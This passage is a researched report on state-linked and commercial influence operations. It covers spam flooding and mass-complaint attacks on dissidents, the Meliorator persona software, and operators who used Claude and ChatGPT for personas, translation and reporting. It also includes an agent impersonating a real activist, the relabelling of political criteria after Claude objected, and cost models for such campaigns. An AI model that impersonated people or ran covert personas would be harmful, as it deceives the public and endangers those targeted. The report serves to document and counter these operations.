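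X can see registration and login data that outsiders can't, so Bier may well have had good grounds for the claim. But his post did not explain how X had traced the accounts to Beijing. The Strategist's *Too casually, X tells us how Beijing is spamming Chinese users* noted that he was also answering users who complained that Chinese-language search had become unusable. Blaming a hostile government is less embarrassing for a company than admitting that it can't stop gambling advertisements.

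DFRLab's *Spambots continue to suppress speech and enable harassment of the Chinese community* (2024) reached the opposite conclusion about both the 2022 spam and a later wave. On 13 May 2024, the day Australian television broke a story about a Chinese spy, X searches for "Australia" in Chinese returned mostly spam. Searches for many other places had the same problem, which suggested that, despite the timing, the spam was not meant to censor the story. The gambling advertisements linked to working betting sites, and their operators targeted places with popular sports teams. No account advertised both gambling and sexual services, which suggested that separate businesses ran the two kinds of account.

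These findings are hard to reconcile with a single government-run network, but they don't rule out government involvement. Officials could pay commercial spammers to post more during protests. DFRLab also found signs that accounts harassing the journalist Vicky Xu, probably on behalf of the state, came from a vendor that supplied ordinary spammers. If the state and commercial spammers buy accounts from the same sellers, researchers can't tell them apart by similar usernames and creation dates. A better test would compare the amount of spam for the same search terms before, during and after several protests. Spam from a censorship campaign should rise sharply during protests and then fall, while commercial spam should change little unless the spammers follow popular searches.

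### Penalties against critics of China

A network can also hide someone's posts by making the platform believe that the person has broken its rules. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from a ChatGPT account that OpenAI linked to someone associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user asked ChatGPT to edit progress reports on what they called "cyber special operations", according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). OpenAI banned the account and looked for traces of the operations elsewhere online.

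One of the reports claimed that 300 operators in a single province were working on influence operations, and others mentioned similar teams in other provinces. The user listed more than a hundred tactics, including flooding critical conversations with irrelevant posts. This supports the view that Chinese police use search flooding or something like it, but it doesn't link them to the escort advertisements on X. The user also said the teams had tried Chinese open-weight models, but OpenAI could not confirm this.

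The dissident Hui Bo was one of the targets. The user claimed that operators had posted abusive replies to his tweets and provoked him into arguing, then filed thousands of complaints about his answers to trigger X's automated enforcement. The user also claimed to have created dozens of accounts with his name and picture, so that people searching for him would find a fake instead.

OpenAI found that X had restricted Hui's account by 29 November 2025, and that search results showed several lookalike accounts instead of the real one. It also found five accounts on the smaller platform Bluesky that appeared to impersonate him, all created on the same day in December 2024. But it could not tell whether anyone had sent the complaints, so X may have restricted the account for another reason.

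The evidence is clearer for the campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. In mid-October 2025, after she criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia, the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit her. The plan included fake emails from foreign residents complaining about her views on immigration, and posts stirring up anger about American tariffs. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to edit a progress report, which indicated that the campaign had gone ahead without its help.

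The report named a hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont", and OpenAI found the same unusual phrase on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv, with memes that matched the report's themes. That is strong evidence that the user knew about a real operation. But hardly anyone had noticed it. The most popular YouTube video had four views, and the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108. The user said platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts in the first few days, so OpenAI probably saw only part of it.

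| Claim by the ChatGPT user | What OpenAI could establish |
|---|---|
| 300 operators worked in one province | No independent confirmation |
| Mass complaints led X to restrict Hui Bo's account | X had restricted it, but the cause is unknown |
| Lookalike accounts displaced Hui Bo in searches | Lookalikes appeared on X and Bluesky, but their operators are unknown |
| The campaign against Takaichi went ahead | Matching hashtags and memes appeared, with very little engagement |
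| A unit made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, and under 150 drew more than 300 shares or comments | No independent confirmation of the totals |

The last claim is fairly believable because officials who report on their own work have every reason to exaggerate its success, yet by this count fewer than 0.3% of the posts attracted much of a reaction. The figure is a weaker measure of how well the attacks on Hui worked, since complaints and lookalike accounts can hide a person without attracting any shares or comments.

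The user also claimed that some dissidents had posted less or given up. OpenAI took this seriously because the operators combined online attacks with in-person threats. In one case, according to the user, they posed as American immigration officials and warned a dissident that the dissident's public statements had broken the law. Hui was still active on X at the end of November 2025.

### The US military's covert accounts

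Democracies run fake accounts too. In 2022 Twitter and Meta removed a group of accounts that had spent years promoting American interests, mainly in the Middle East and Central Asia. Meta later linked those on its platforms to people associated with the US military. The Stanford Internet Observatory and the research company Graphika found that the group's average tweet had received about half a like. The two most-followed accounts in Twitter's data openly declared their connection to the military.

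Twitter helped some of the US military's accounts. The Intercept reported in December 2022, based on internal Twitter emails, that US Central Command had sent the company a list of 52 Arabic-language accounts in 2017 and asked for special treatment. Twitter whitelisted accounts to protect them from automated spam and abuse checks, which can make an account less visible. Some of these accounts later hid their connection to the military.

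In June 2024 Reuters revealed that the US military had also run a secret campaign in the Philippines to discredit Sinovac, a Chinese COVID vaccine. Reuters identified at least 300 accounts on X that impersonated Filipinos, almost all of them created in the summer of 2020. Many used the hashtag #Chinaangvirus, Tagalog for "China is the virus". The campaign continued until mid-2021 and spread to other regions, where it exploited Muslims' fears that the vaccine contained pork gelatin. After Reuters asked X about the accounts, the company concluded that they were part of a coordinated bot campaign and removed them.

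A senior US defence official acknowledged the campaign to Reuters, so the attribution is firmer than in the Romanian case or the spam on X. The Pentagon said China had been spreading disinformation blaming the United States for the virus. Sinovac was the first COVID vaccine available in the Philippines, and vaccination there was slow in 2021. But many Filipinos had already lost trust in vaccines after a scandal over a dengue vaccine in 2017, and nobody has measured how many people the American posts discouraged from getting vaccinated.

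## What do language models do inside a network of fake personas?

People who run a network of fake accounts have to invent personas, write their posts, decide which accounts the personas react to, and report the results to an employer or client. Ordinary software could do some of this before language models became useful. In most documented cases, language models now do the writing, translation and paperwork, while people still choose the aims and targets. In a few operations that AI companies uncovered in 2025 and 2026, the model made more of the decisions.

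### Inventing the personas

In July 2024, American investigators searched 968 X accounts that Russian operators had created with software called Meliorator. The broadcaster RT developed the software and the FSB, Russia's Federal Security Service, operated the network, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Leads Efforts Among Federal, International, and Private Sector Partners* (2024). These allegations come from investigators' sworn affidavits, not court findings. X suspended the remaining accounts.

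According to the FBI's *State-Sponsored Russian Media Leverages Meliorator Software for Foreign Malign Influence Activity* (2024), an advisory issued jointly with American military, Dutch and Canadian agencies, operators used Meliorator through a control panel called Brigadir. One tab held the invented identities, called "souls", and another held the actions they could carry out, called "thoughts". Behind the panel, a program called Taras combined the files that controlled the personas and ran the automation tools.

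An operator created a soul by choosing an archetype, a template for a group of accounts with similar politics. The software filled in whatever the operator left blank, such as a location or a biography, and registered the account on X. The operator could then apply a "thought" to one soul or a whole group to make the accounts like, repost or comment on other people's posts.

Some accounts had a full profile, with an AI-generated photo and a few words about their politics, and did most of the posting. Others had almost empty profiles and mainly liked posts. The most convincing personas used data collected from the web instead of AI-generated details. They built up a following and repeated disinformation from other accounts.

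It isn't clear how much of this involved a language model. The FBI's director at the time called the network "Generative AI-enhanced", and the software could choose a message's topic and framing to suit the archetype. But the advisory doesn't name a language model. It names Faker as the tool for photos and biographical details, a free program that normally fills in invented names and addresses from ready-made lists. So there is stronger evidence that AI made the profile pictures than that it wrote the posts.

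Meliorator could also answer direct messages, but it generally avoided them so that nobody had to reply in real time. As of June 2024, it worked only on X, although its code mentioned Facebook and Instagram.

### Choosing when to like or reply

Meliorator's accounts followed prepared scenarios. In March 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, detected a commercial service that let a language model decide some of what its accounts did. The service's network had more than 100 bots, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1054*.

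Candid.Technology reported that Claude wrote for the personas and decided when they should comment on, like or share posts from the real accounts they targeted. The operators kept a record of each persona's characteristics, past engagement and favourite themes, which would have helped it stay consistent. If someone accused a persona of being a bot, its instructions were to reply with humour or sarcasm.

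The service ran at least four campaigns that resembled state-sponsored operations, but Anthropic did not link them to any government. The case is good evidence that a model can manage personas for such campaigns, but weak evidence that a state paid for them.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a much larger platform, whose operator used Claude Code, a programming tool, to build dashboards for running fake accounts. The platform managed about 1,000 fake X accounts and mainly targeted Malaysia. Anthropic linked it to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul. Customers could set how many artificial views each target should receive, and one request was for a million views on the Malaysian prime minister's account.

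In that case the model wrote much of the software that managed the accounts. The dashboards recorded millions of likes and views for one official, but Anthropic could not verify these figures. The operator also sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator. Anthropic found no evidence that it got one.

### Personas designed for one target

The most ambitious plans for AI personas come from the internal documents of GoLaxy, a data company in Beijing. Goldstein and Benson published the leaked documents in a Vanderbilt University archive (*The GoLaxy Documents*). The leak runs to 399 pages, according to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026).

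Benson and Goldstein (2026) explain in *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* that the documents describe a system that collects people's social media posts, builds a profile of each target and then uses an adaptable AI persona to engage and manipulate that person. Meliorator's archetypes, by contrast, were designed around the persona's supposed politics, not the person reading the post. Defense One (2025) reported that GoLaxy had profiles of 117 US lawmakers and more than 2,000 other people. GoLaxy's work on Taiwan included monitoring politicians and tracking public opinion during elections.

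GoLaxy has close links to the Chinese state. A research institute of the state-controlled Chinese Academy of Sciences founded it in 2010, and a deputy director of that institute has chaired it, according to the researchers' essay in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025). But no public evidence confirms that the government controls the company. The claim that it works for Chinese intelligence and military bodies comes from GoLaxy itself, which has reason to exaggerate because it wants government contracts.

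The personas are the least certain part. The Record wrote that the documents seemed to describe an army of personas that was already operational. But Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) wrote in *Cheap Tricks*, a November review for the research company Graphika, that they had not yet seen compelling evidence of such a campaign. A profile of an American lawmaker shows that GoLaxy was interested in that person, but not that a persona ever made contact.

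### Images and video

*We Say You Want a Revolution* (Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues, 2025) describes a network of more than 50 X accounts that urged Iranians to overthrow their government. The researchers, mostly from the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, called it PRISONBREAK. Its operators created the accounts in 2023 but published 99.5% of the posts after January 2025.

On 23 June 2025, Israel bombed Evin Prison in Tehran, where Iran holds many political prisoners. While the strikes were reportedly still under way, one of the accounts posted an AI-generated video of an explosion at the prison's entrance. Several international news outlets republished it as real. About half an hour later, the accounts began telling people the area was safe and urging them to free the prisoners. One of these posts got 46,000 views, but the rest got almost no engagement.

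The network also used AI to make a music video in which three well-known Iranian singers appeared to perform a protest song with new lyrics calling for revolution. One singer's neck tattoo kept appearing and disappearing. For other posts, the network used only ordinary editing, such as cropping an old protest video that it then claimed to have filmed nearby.

In this case, the evidence of AI use concerns images, video and sound, and people seem to have run the accounts. Posting increased at about 9:30 a.m. Tehran time and dropped after 6:30 p.m. Software could be scheduled to post during those hours, but an operator would have little reason to do that. At least 75% of the posts came through X's website, although most people use the phone app. Fittarelli and colleagues concluded that a professional team was working at desks.

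The researchers judged that an Israeli government agency, or a contractor working closely with one, was most likely responsible, though they could not prove it and considered American involvement possible but less likely. Part of their case is that the operators seemed to know about the prison bombing in advance. The fake video appeared about 48 minutes after the first strike, but the researchers accept that a professional group could conceivably have made it from scratch in that time. The close match between the network's messages and Israel's military operations over several weeks is stronger evidence than that one video.

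It is harder to say who was behind the videos described in *Pundit by Prompt*, another Graphika study (Sadek and Turner, 2026). The study found more than 300 accounts and channels on YouTube, Facebook, TikTok, X and smaller sites. Some featured invented AI presenters, one of whom appeared on 154 channels. More than 140 YouTube channels carried deepfakes of real people, including the American broadcaster Rachel Maddow.

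Much of the commentary was factual, but it repeatedly criticized the West and praised China. The channels used similar templates and promoted the same videos, so Sadek and Turner think the channels probably shared tools for making content. The two could not identify the operators or confirm that the channels belonged to one network. Some operators may simply have wanted to make money, since videos about gold, silver and investment were common. Most of the YouTube videos were labeled as containing AI-generated or altered material, but some viewers still subscribed and left questions for the presenters.

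### Drafting and translation

Most documented uses of language models are simpler than this. In the two Chinese campaigns that OpenAI disclosed in June 2026, the operators had already decided what to say and used ChatGPT to word it.

In the campaign against American data centres, which OpenAI named "Data Center Bandwagon", the users wrote their prompts in Chinese and asked for short English comments. They had ChatGPT turn a local newspaper's report about electricity prices into a comic strip. They also posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States, including mothers, students and clerks, to encourage a former Chinese police officer living there to criticise American policy. ChatGPT refused their requests for personal attacks on the dissident Li Ying.

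The users behind the "Tech and Tariffs" campaign asked a language model for bulk comments in a colloquial tone, within a length limit, in English, Italian, Japanese and the traditional Chinese characters used in Taiwan. They also wanted cartoons that showed President Trump but never Xi Jinping. One user called the accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for accounts that flood a platform with comments.

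OpenAI did not say how many accounts either campaign used, and most of the posts it found had little or no engagement. The "Tech and Tariffs" users wrote like people who worked in China's public security system, but OpenAI could not identify their employer. A related set of X accounts falsely claimed that ChatGPT had leaked their personal data. Those posts did not appear to come from OpenAI's models, so the operators probably wrote them by hand or used another company's model.

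Translation can matter more than drafting because it lets operators work in languages they don't know. In a separate covert recruitment case, Anthropic found that someone who knew no Arabic was using Claude to approach people in Syria who might inform on Uyghur fighters. Claude drafted messages in the regional dialect, translated replies as they arrived, and checked the wording in the role of an Arabic-speaking expert. Anthropic thinks, with low confidence, that the user was a contractor for Chinese state security.

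A Russian campaign used ChatGPT to promote a think tank called the International Burke Institute. On its website, the institute claimed an address in Israel and published a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) found that the users, who were very likely in Russia, generated posts linking to the site and replies to real writers on Substack. They told ChatGPT to remove any linguistic clues that they were Russian.

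ChatGPT did not write the institute's articles. OpenAI checked 36 of them and found that the operators had copied 34 from elsewhere. The operators credited one, on migration, to an Australian professor of food chemistry. Another text referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition", a mistranslation of "traffic-light coalition" that kept the Russian word for a traffic light. The introduction to Brandt's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* therefore overstates ChatGPT's role when it says the operation used it to build the institute, complete with papers. The operators got most of the institute's apparent authority by using other people's work and names without permission.

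The institute says it operates in Israel and publishes original research, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI links Tel Aviv-based think tank to Russian influence operation*. OpenAI found signs that a few real people in Israel may have represented the institute, but it could not tell how they were connected to the users in Russia, and it did not name a Russian agency. The institute's own accounts had few followers, but the operation also included about a dozen Telegram channels, which generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the operation at the lower end of Category Three on the Breakout Scale.

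### The quality of the output

In the nine case studies that Sadek and Fulde-Hardy reviewed, operators mostly used AI to produce more material, although many researchers had expected language models to make fake accounts much more convincing. The operators were often careless. CopyCop, a Russian-linked operation that set up more than 200 websites in 2025, sometimes accidentally left its AI prompts in published articles. A Chinese network rewrote stories from the state broadcaster CGTN to hide their source, but left CGTN's logo on some of the pictures.

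High view counts didn't necessarily mean that people engaged with the videos. Shadow Play, a group of at least 30 pro-China YouTube channels, produced more than 4,500 videos with AI voices and gained 120 million views. Some of the videos had no comments, and the comments on others probably came from fake accounts.

This evidence probably makes AI-written operations look less competent than they are, because investigators can easily find an article with a prompt left in it but may never notice a persona that writes well and posts sparingly. The review is also a year old, and models have improved since. Still, it shows that several state-linked operators were willing to publish poor work, perhaps because their clients or superiors cared more about volume.

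### Monitoring and reports to superiors

Operators also use language models for office work. The "Data Center Bandwagon" users had ChatGPT edit their work reports, extract usernames, format data for spreadsheets and write code to automate logins on several platforms. One of the users promoting IBI repeatedly asked for Russian summaries of the Telegram channels' posts. The summaries may have been for a manager who didn't read German or French, but OpenAI doesn't say who received them.

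Monitoring can become surveillance. A "Tech and Tariffs" user asked ChatGPT to design a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons" and send warnings. ChatGPT gave about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data but did not explain how to collect it.

The most detailed example of AI being used to manage staff comes from the Central African Republic, where a Russian-speaking operator produced propaganda for a local radio station. Anthropic linked the operator to Politology, an influence group that grew out of the Wagner mercenary company and that Russian foreign intelligence is thought to have taken over. The operator used Claude to write employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, to help score employees' articles, and to recommend whom to keep or dismiss. When Claude objected to the political criteria, the operator relabelled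 them in neutral terms and continued.

In these cases, people set the criteria and acted on the results. Anyone who only read the posts or listened to the broadcasts would not have seen the model's work.

### How much ran without people?

Two other cases from Anthropic's 2026 report were more automated, although neither has a proven link to a government. In Bangladesh, one person used a program to repeatedly send Claude the same request for 15 headlines, three detailed false stories and 15 prompts for an image generator. Other software turned the results into videos and scheduled them for YouTube well in advance. The operation used 29 Claude accounts and produced at least 300 false stories supporting the Awami League, which lost power in 2024. Anthropic found no proof that the party was involved.

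This needed little supervision, but it was more like an assembly line than a set of independent personas. Claude filled in a fixed template and didn't have to assess reactions to the previous batch.

An operation linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition movement, used Claude to impersonate a real activist. The operators copied his Telegram account and told an AI agent that it was now him. (An agent is a system in which a model works through a series of steps and can use other software.) The agent studied about 8,400 of his posts to imitate his style, then held live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise that AI was involved.

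The agent kept long-term memory files with approved sources, banned words and rules for managing accounts, so it could keep producing content without someone directing every session. People still updated the files, and a committee approved content. At least four of the people involved worked for the movement's official media, though Anthropic could not establish how far the movement's leadership controlled the operation.

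The table runs roughly from the least automated case to the most.

| Case | What AI did | What people did | Who was behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISONBREAK | Made images, video and sound | Probably ran the accounts | Most likely an Israeli agency or contractor |
| IBI | Wrote promotional posts and replies, made logos, summarised channels | Copied articles and chose the message | Users very likely in Russia, employer unknown |
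| The two Chinese campaigns | Wrote comments, drew cartoons, edited reports | Chose messages and targets | Probably a government contractor in one, employer unknown in the other |
| Meliorator | Made profile pictures and possibly text | Chose archetypes and scenarios for the software to run | RT and the FSB, according to the US government |
| Anthropic's 2025 case | Wrote for personas and chose when they reacted | Set up the service and its rules | A commercial service with unknown clients |
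| Bangladeshi news pipeline | Wrote stories in fixed batches | Built the system and chose the themes | One person, with no proven link to a party |
| MEK-linked agent | Held conversations and worked from stored memory | Updated the memory and approved content | People working for an exiled opposition movement |

GoLaxy would belong near the bottom of the table if its documents describe a working system. The *Pundit by Prompt* channels can't be graded because outsiders don't know who or what chooses their subjects and writes their scripts.

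The more automated cases did not reach more people. PRISONBREAK's fake video fooled international newsrooms after one account posted it at the right moment. Anthropic found no evidence that the Bangladeshi stories spread beyond the channels that published them.

### The forecast of AI swarms

In 2026, the journal *Science* published a forecast of "AI swarms", groups of AI personas that could run an influence operation with little human direction. Unlike accounts in older bot networks, each persona would remember earlier conversations, change its approach when people responded badly and coordinate with other personas without a shared script.

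Investigators have already seen memory in use. Besides the MEK-linked agent, Anthropic found an operation against the Muslim Brotherhood that it linked with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates. The operation managed about 300 fake influencer accounts. Its operator used a Claude persona called "Deadshot" and loaded the same file of aims and doctrine into hundreds of sessions, but this memory consisted mainly of orders. The MEK-linked operation came closer to the forecast because it also analysed nearly 52,000 archived messages and built psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran.

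The evidence that models adapt is weaker. Claude could adjust its side of a conversation as the activist's contacts replied, and the Malaysian dashboards measured likes and views. Neither case shows a system testing messages on real people and changing its own strategy without an operator's decision. Russian hackers have automated that kind of trial and error for malware, using agents that rewrote a program until security software no longer detected it. Evading detection is an easier problem because the agents can check immediately whether they have succeeded. Likes are also easy to count, but they are a poor measure of whether a reader's opinion has changed.

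Fake personas that coordinate without a script are still only a forecast outside researchers' simulations. The networks in these cases worked from central instructions. One of them, which Anthropic traced to a French advertising agency, ran about 70 fake news sites in some 20 languages and rewrote the same stories with opposite political slants for different audiences. In September 2025, its sites published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other, which personas coordinating freely would not have needed to do.

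Anthropic's tests also suggest that full autonomy was still difficult in 2026. Its Mythos Preview model ran influence campaigns better than earlier models but needed substantial human direction for most steps, according to *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of the results. It could not manage a network of personas effectively by itself. The version with complete safety training refused the task. Newer models may need less help, and a swarm that worked well would be harder to find than the operations described here, so the lack of a documented case is only moderate evidence that no such swarm exists.

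### Why open-weight models hide the work

Almost everything known about how operators use language models comes from the companies that run those models. When someone uses ChatGPT or Claude, the prompts and answers pass through the company's servers, so its investigators can read them, compare the answers with posts elsewhere and ban the account. They may see a plan before the operators publish any of it.

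An open-weight model can run on the operator's own computers, so its developer receives no prompts and has no account to ban. Outside investigators then have only the published posts to study, as they did with PRISONBREAK. They may be able to tell that AI made a picture, but they won't see it draft a report or choose a target. (If the operator rents a server, the company that owns it may have some records, but the model's developer still has none.)

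Operators can also remove the safety training from an open-weight model. *Beyond Spam Bots* (Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia, 2026) tested eight models with requests for misinformation, and an open model without its safety training complied most often.

There are signs that Chinese operators use open-weight models. GoLaxy's public platform works with DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, according to Goldstein and Benson's essay, and the reports on "cyber special operations" also mention Chinese open-weight models. The published cases therefore probably overrepresent people who used American services and may leave out the more careful operators.

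A company that catches an operation sees only the part that went through its own model. The Bangladeshi operator's image prompts probably went to another company's software, because Claude could not generate images. OpenAI doesn't know why the "Data Center Bandwagon" and "Tech and Tariffs" users reached ChatGPT through VPNs, which hide a user's location, when they could have used a Chinese model instead. They may have wanted better English, or they may not have expected OpenAI to look.

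## How much cheaper does generative AI make an influence operation?

A language model probably cuts the cost of writing short posts by two-thirds or more. The total cost of an operation usually falls by a smaller percentage, because operators also have to review the text, buy accounts and replace those that platforms remove, get the posts in front of people, and manage staff and clients. Nobody has published an operation's financial records from before and after it adopted AI, so anyone estimating the savings has to combine separate evidence about each of these costs.

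### Musser's cost model

Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, compared two ways of producing social media posts. In one, a person writes every post. In the other, a model drafts the posts and a person approves, lightly edits or rejects each draft. The formulas are:

cost per human-written post = w / L

cost per usable post from a model and a reviewer = (w / (α × L) + IC) / p

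Here w is the hourly wage and L is the number of posts a person writes in an hour. The speed-up, α, is how many times faster a person can prompt for and review a draft than write a post. IC is the cost of running the model for one draft, and p is the share of drafts that are usable. Dividing by p spreads the cost of the rejected drafts over the usable ones.

Musser took wage and output figures from press reports about Russian troll farms. Pay ranged from $1.41 to $9.53 an hour, and staff wrote between 5 and 25 posts an hour. A human-written post costs an average of 44 cents over these ranges. Musser assumed that AI would speed up the work by a factor of 2 to 10, based on studies of programmers who worked with AI assistants.

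Across 10,000 random draws from these ranges, the model became worth using, on average, when 25% of its drafts were usable (95% interval: 12% to 51%). This threshold is low because running the model costs little compared with wages. If a reviewer can check four drafts in the time it takes to write one post, the operation breaks even when one draft in four is usable.

If 75% of drafts were usable, the operator would cut content costs by over 67%. Over a campaign of 10 million posts, that would save about $3 million, with a 95% interval of $430,000 to $9.4 million. The evidence on wages is limited, and reviewing propaganda may not be much like reviewing code. The estimate also excludes the cost of accounts and distribution, and Musser notes that maintaining many accounts often costs more than writing the posts.

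### The same calculation with 2026 prices

Model prices now vary widely. In September 2026, OpenAI listed a price of $10 per million input tokens (words or parts of words) for GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable model. Doubleword, a company that hosts models, charged $0.09 per million input tokens and $0.18 per million output tokens for DeepSeek V4-Flash, a Chinese open-weight model.

The other figures in this example are assumptions:

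- The wage is $6 an hour, slightly above the middle of Musser's range to allow for inflation.
- A person writes 15 posts an hour or reviews 90 drafts, which are the midpoints of Musser's ranges.
- 75% of drafts are usable with either model.
- Each draft takes 1,000 input tokens, for the instructions and the post it answers, and 500 output tokens, most of them reasoning that the model does before writing.
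- Astra's output costs $50 per million tokens, five times as much as its input.

| | Human writer | V4-Flash and reviewer | Astra and reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per post or draft | $6 / 15 = $0.40 | $6 / 90 = $0.0667 | $6 / 90 = $0.0667 |
| Input per draft | None | $0.00009 | $0.01 |
| Output per draft | None | $0.00009 | $0.025 |
| Total per draft | Not applicable | $0.0668 | $0.1017 |
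| Cost per usable post (total / 0.75) | $0.40 | $0.089 | $0.136 |
| Saving | | 78% | 66% |

The saving is close to Musser's, even though the cheaper model, V4-Flash, costs almost nothing to run. The reviewer's wages make up more than 99% of the cost, so further cuts in the model's price would barely matter. The assumed wage hardly affects the percentage saved either, because a higher wage raises the cost of both writing and reviewing.

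Astra is an upper bound on cost, since OpenAI also sells cheaper models. Even if every Astra draft were usable, a post would cost about 10 cents, still more than with V4-Flash. On these assumptions, an operator would need a reason other than cost to choose Astra, such as better writing.

The big remaining saving would come from not reviewing the drafts. At these prices, V4-Flash could generate 10,000 posts for $1.80, while human writers would cost $4,000. Musser thought full automation might suit a campaign that only wants to distract people, where the quality of each post matters little. But full automation also lets embarrassing mistakes through, like the AI prompts that CopyCop left in its articles.

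### What fake accounts cost

To open an account, an operator usually needs a phone number that can receive a verification code. Vendors sell these verifications in bulk. In December 2025, the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* introduced an index of verification prices for more than 500 platforms in every country.

Over the year to July 2025, the average price of a verification was $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers must show photo identification. It was $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia. Worldwide, verifications averaged $0.10 for X or Instagram and $0.11 for TikTok, but $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp.

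Telegram and WhatsApp accounts are tied to visible phone numbers, so an operator who wants to pass as a local needs a local number. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, account prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp. The researchers found no link between elections and prices for Facebook or Instagram, where someone can use an account registered in one country to post about another. They think influence operations probably caused the increases, but they can't tell from the prices who was buying. Domestic parties and scammers could also want more accounts before an election.

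The list price can understate what a working account costs. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large provider and over 90% with another. At the first provider, a buyer who had to pay for failed attempts would spend nearly five times the list price per working account. The index is also a better guide to what small buyers pay than to what governments pay, since governments often have their own infrastructure.

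Paying for a verification gets an operator only an empty account, which still needs a profile and picture. At $6 an hour, 15 minutes of work on these would cost $1.50, or 15 times the average price of a verification for X. AI can reduce that cost too, as software like Meliorator did by filling in its personas' details automatically.

### What fake engagement costs

NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga regularly buys fake engagement to see whether platforms remove it. In its latest experiment, described in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026), the centre bought likes, comments, shares, views and followers for 126 non-political posts on seven platforms between September and November 2025.

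They report spending €252 on more than 100,000 fake engagements from 30,011 accounts, or about a quarter of a cent per engagement. The exact cost is uncertain because their summary gives the same €252 as the cost of a separate test with advertisements. Five weeks later, the seven platforms had removed an average of 50.4% of the accounts, up from 13% in 2024. This is an unweighted average of rates that ranged from 4% to 96%, so the share of all 30,011 accounts removed may be different.

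| Platform | Fake accounts removed after five weeks | Fake engagement still there after four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 70% |
| X | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% |
| Facebook | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | 22% | 84% |
| TikTok | 4% | 68% or 83% |

(Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues give two different figures for TikTok.)

Deleting an account doesn't necessarily delete its engagement. VKontakte, a Russian social network, deleted nearly all the accounts but left most of their engagement in place. Vendors delivered about 76.5% of the orders within three days, down from 96% in 2024. Feeds favour recent posts, so a fake like may help a post spread even if it disappears after a month.

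Advertising can buy views from real people, which fake engagement doesn't guarantee. In the separate test, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues spent €130 on advertisements from fake accounts and got 206,234 views, at about 63 cents per thousand. The advertisements got only 200 likes, fewer than one per thousand views. The price of a view is a very poor guide to what it would cost to change someone's mind.

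### The budget for a whole operation

A well-known account can give a post far more reach than good writing can. OpenAI found an example involving Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. A user linked to Rybar had ChatGPT write seven posts from a single prompt, and six different X accounts each published one. The most successful post, on an account with over 600,000 followers, got more than 150,000 views, while another, on an account with 827 followers, got 57. All six cost practically the same to write, so the price per post is a poor guide to the cost of reaching an audience.

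The same user asked ChatGPT to edit and translate commercial proposals for covert campaigns in Africa. The most ambitious had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. The services included running accounts on X and Telegram, a bilingual website posing as investigative journalism, paid articles in French-language media and a network of accounts to amplify the material. One proposal also called for local agents and large events. Because these were sales pitches and OpenAI found no sign of the activities on the ground, the budget shows only what Rybar hoped to charge.

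Suppose a $600,000 operation published 100,000 short posts a year. (OpenAI doesn't report the number of posts.) At the costs in the table, V4-Flash and a reviewer would produce them for about $8,900, compared with $40,000 for human writers. The operator would save about $31,000, or around 5% of the total budget. An operation that did little except post comments would save a much larger share.

Large operations have also employed many people. In 2016, Russia's Internet Research Agency had a team of 400 and published almost 1,000 pieces of content a week at its peak, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. That is about 2.5 pieces per person per week, far below the hourly quotas in Musser's sources. The two rates can't measure the same kind of work, but the gap between them suggests that the team spent much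 of its time on something other than writing posts.

The Chinese "cyber special operations" reportedly relied on hundreds of people even when using AI models, and text generation can't replace work such as threatening dissidents in person. Musser speculates that a department whose rewards depend on the size of its staff has a reason to avoid using AI to save labour.

### DCWeekly before and after AI

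The best evidence from a real operation comes from DCWeekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet. In December 2023, the BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed it as part of a Russian influence operation. The site mixed invented stories, mostly about Ukrainian corruption, with a constant supply of ordinary news that made it look genuine. Tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated its invented story that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts.

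Until 20 September 2023, the operators copied articles almost word for word from other sites, mainly The Gateway Pundit and RT. They then started using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles, many from Fox News and Russian state media. Researchers could date the change because an article published that day included a notice that GPT-3 had generated it. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) compared the site before and after the switch, using 22,889 articles from April to November 2023.

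After the switch, DCWeekly published 2.4 times as many articles a day. Wack and colleagues compared this with the busier part of the earlier period, because the site had slowed down in the two months before the switch and including those months would have exaggerated the increase.

The articles' subjects also changed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score for whether an article mentioned guns rose from 0.29 in June to 0.69 in October, and the score for crime rose from 0.61 to 0.83. Hamas attacked Israel that October, but both increases remained after the researchers controlled for coverage of Ukraine and Israel.

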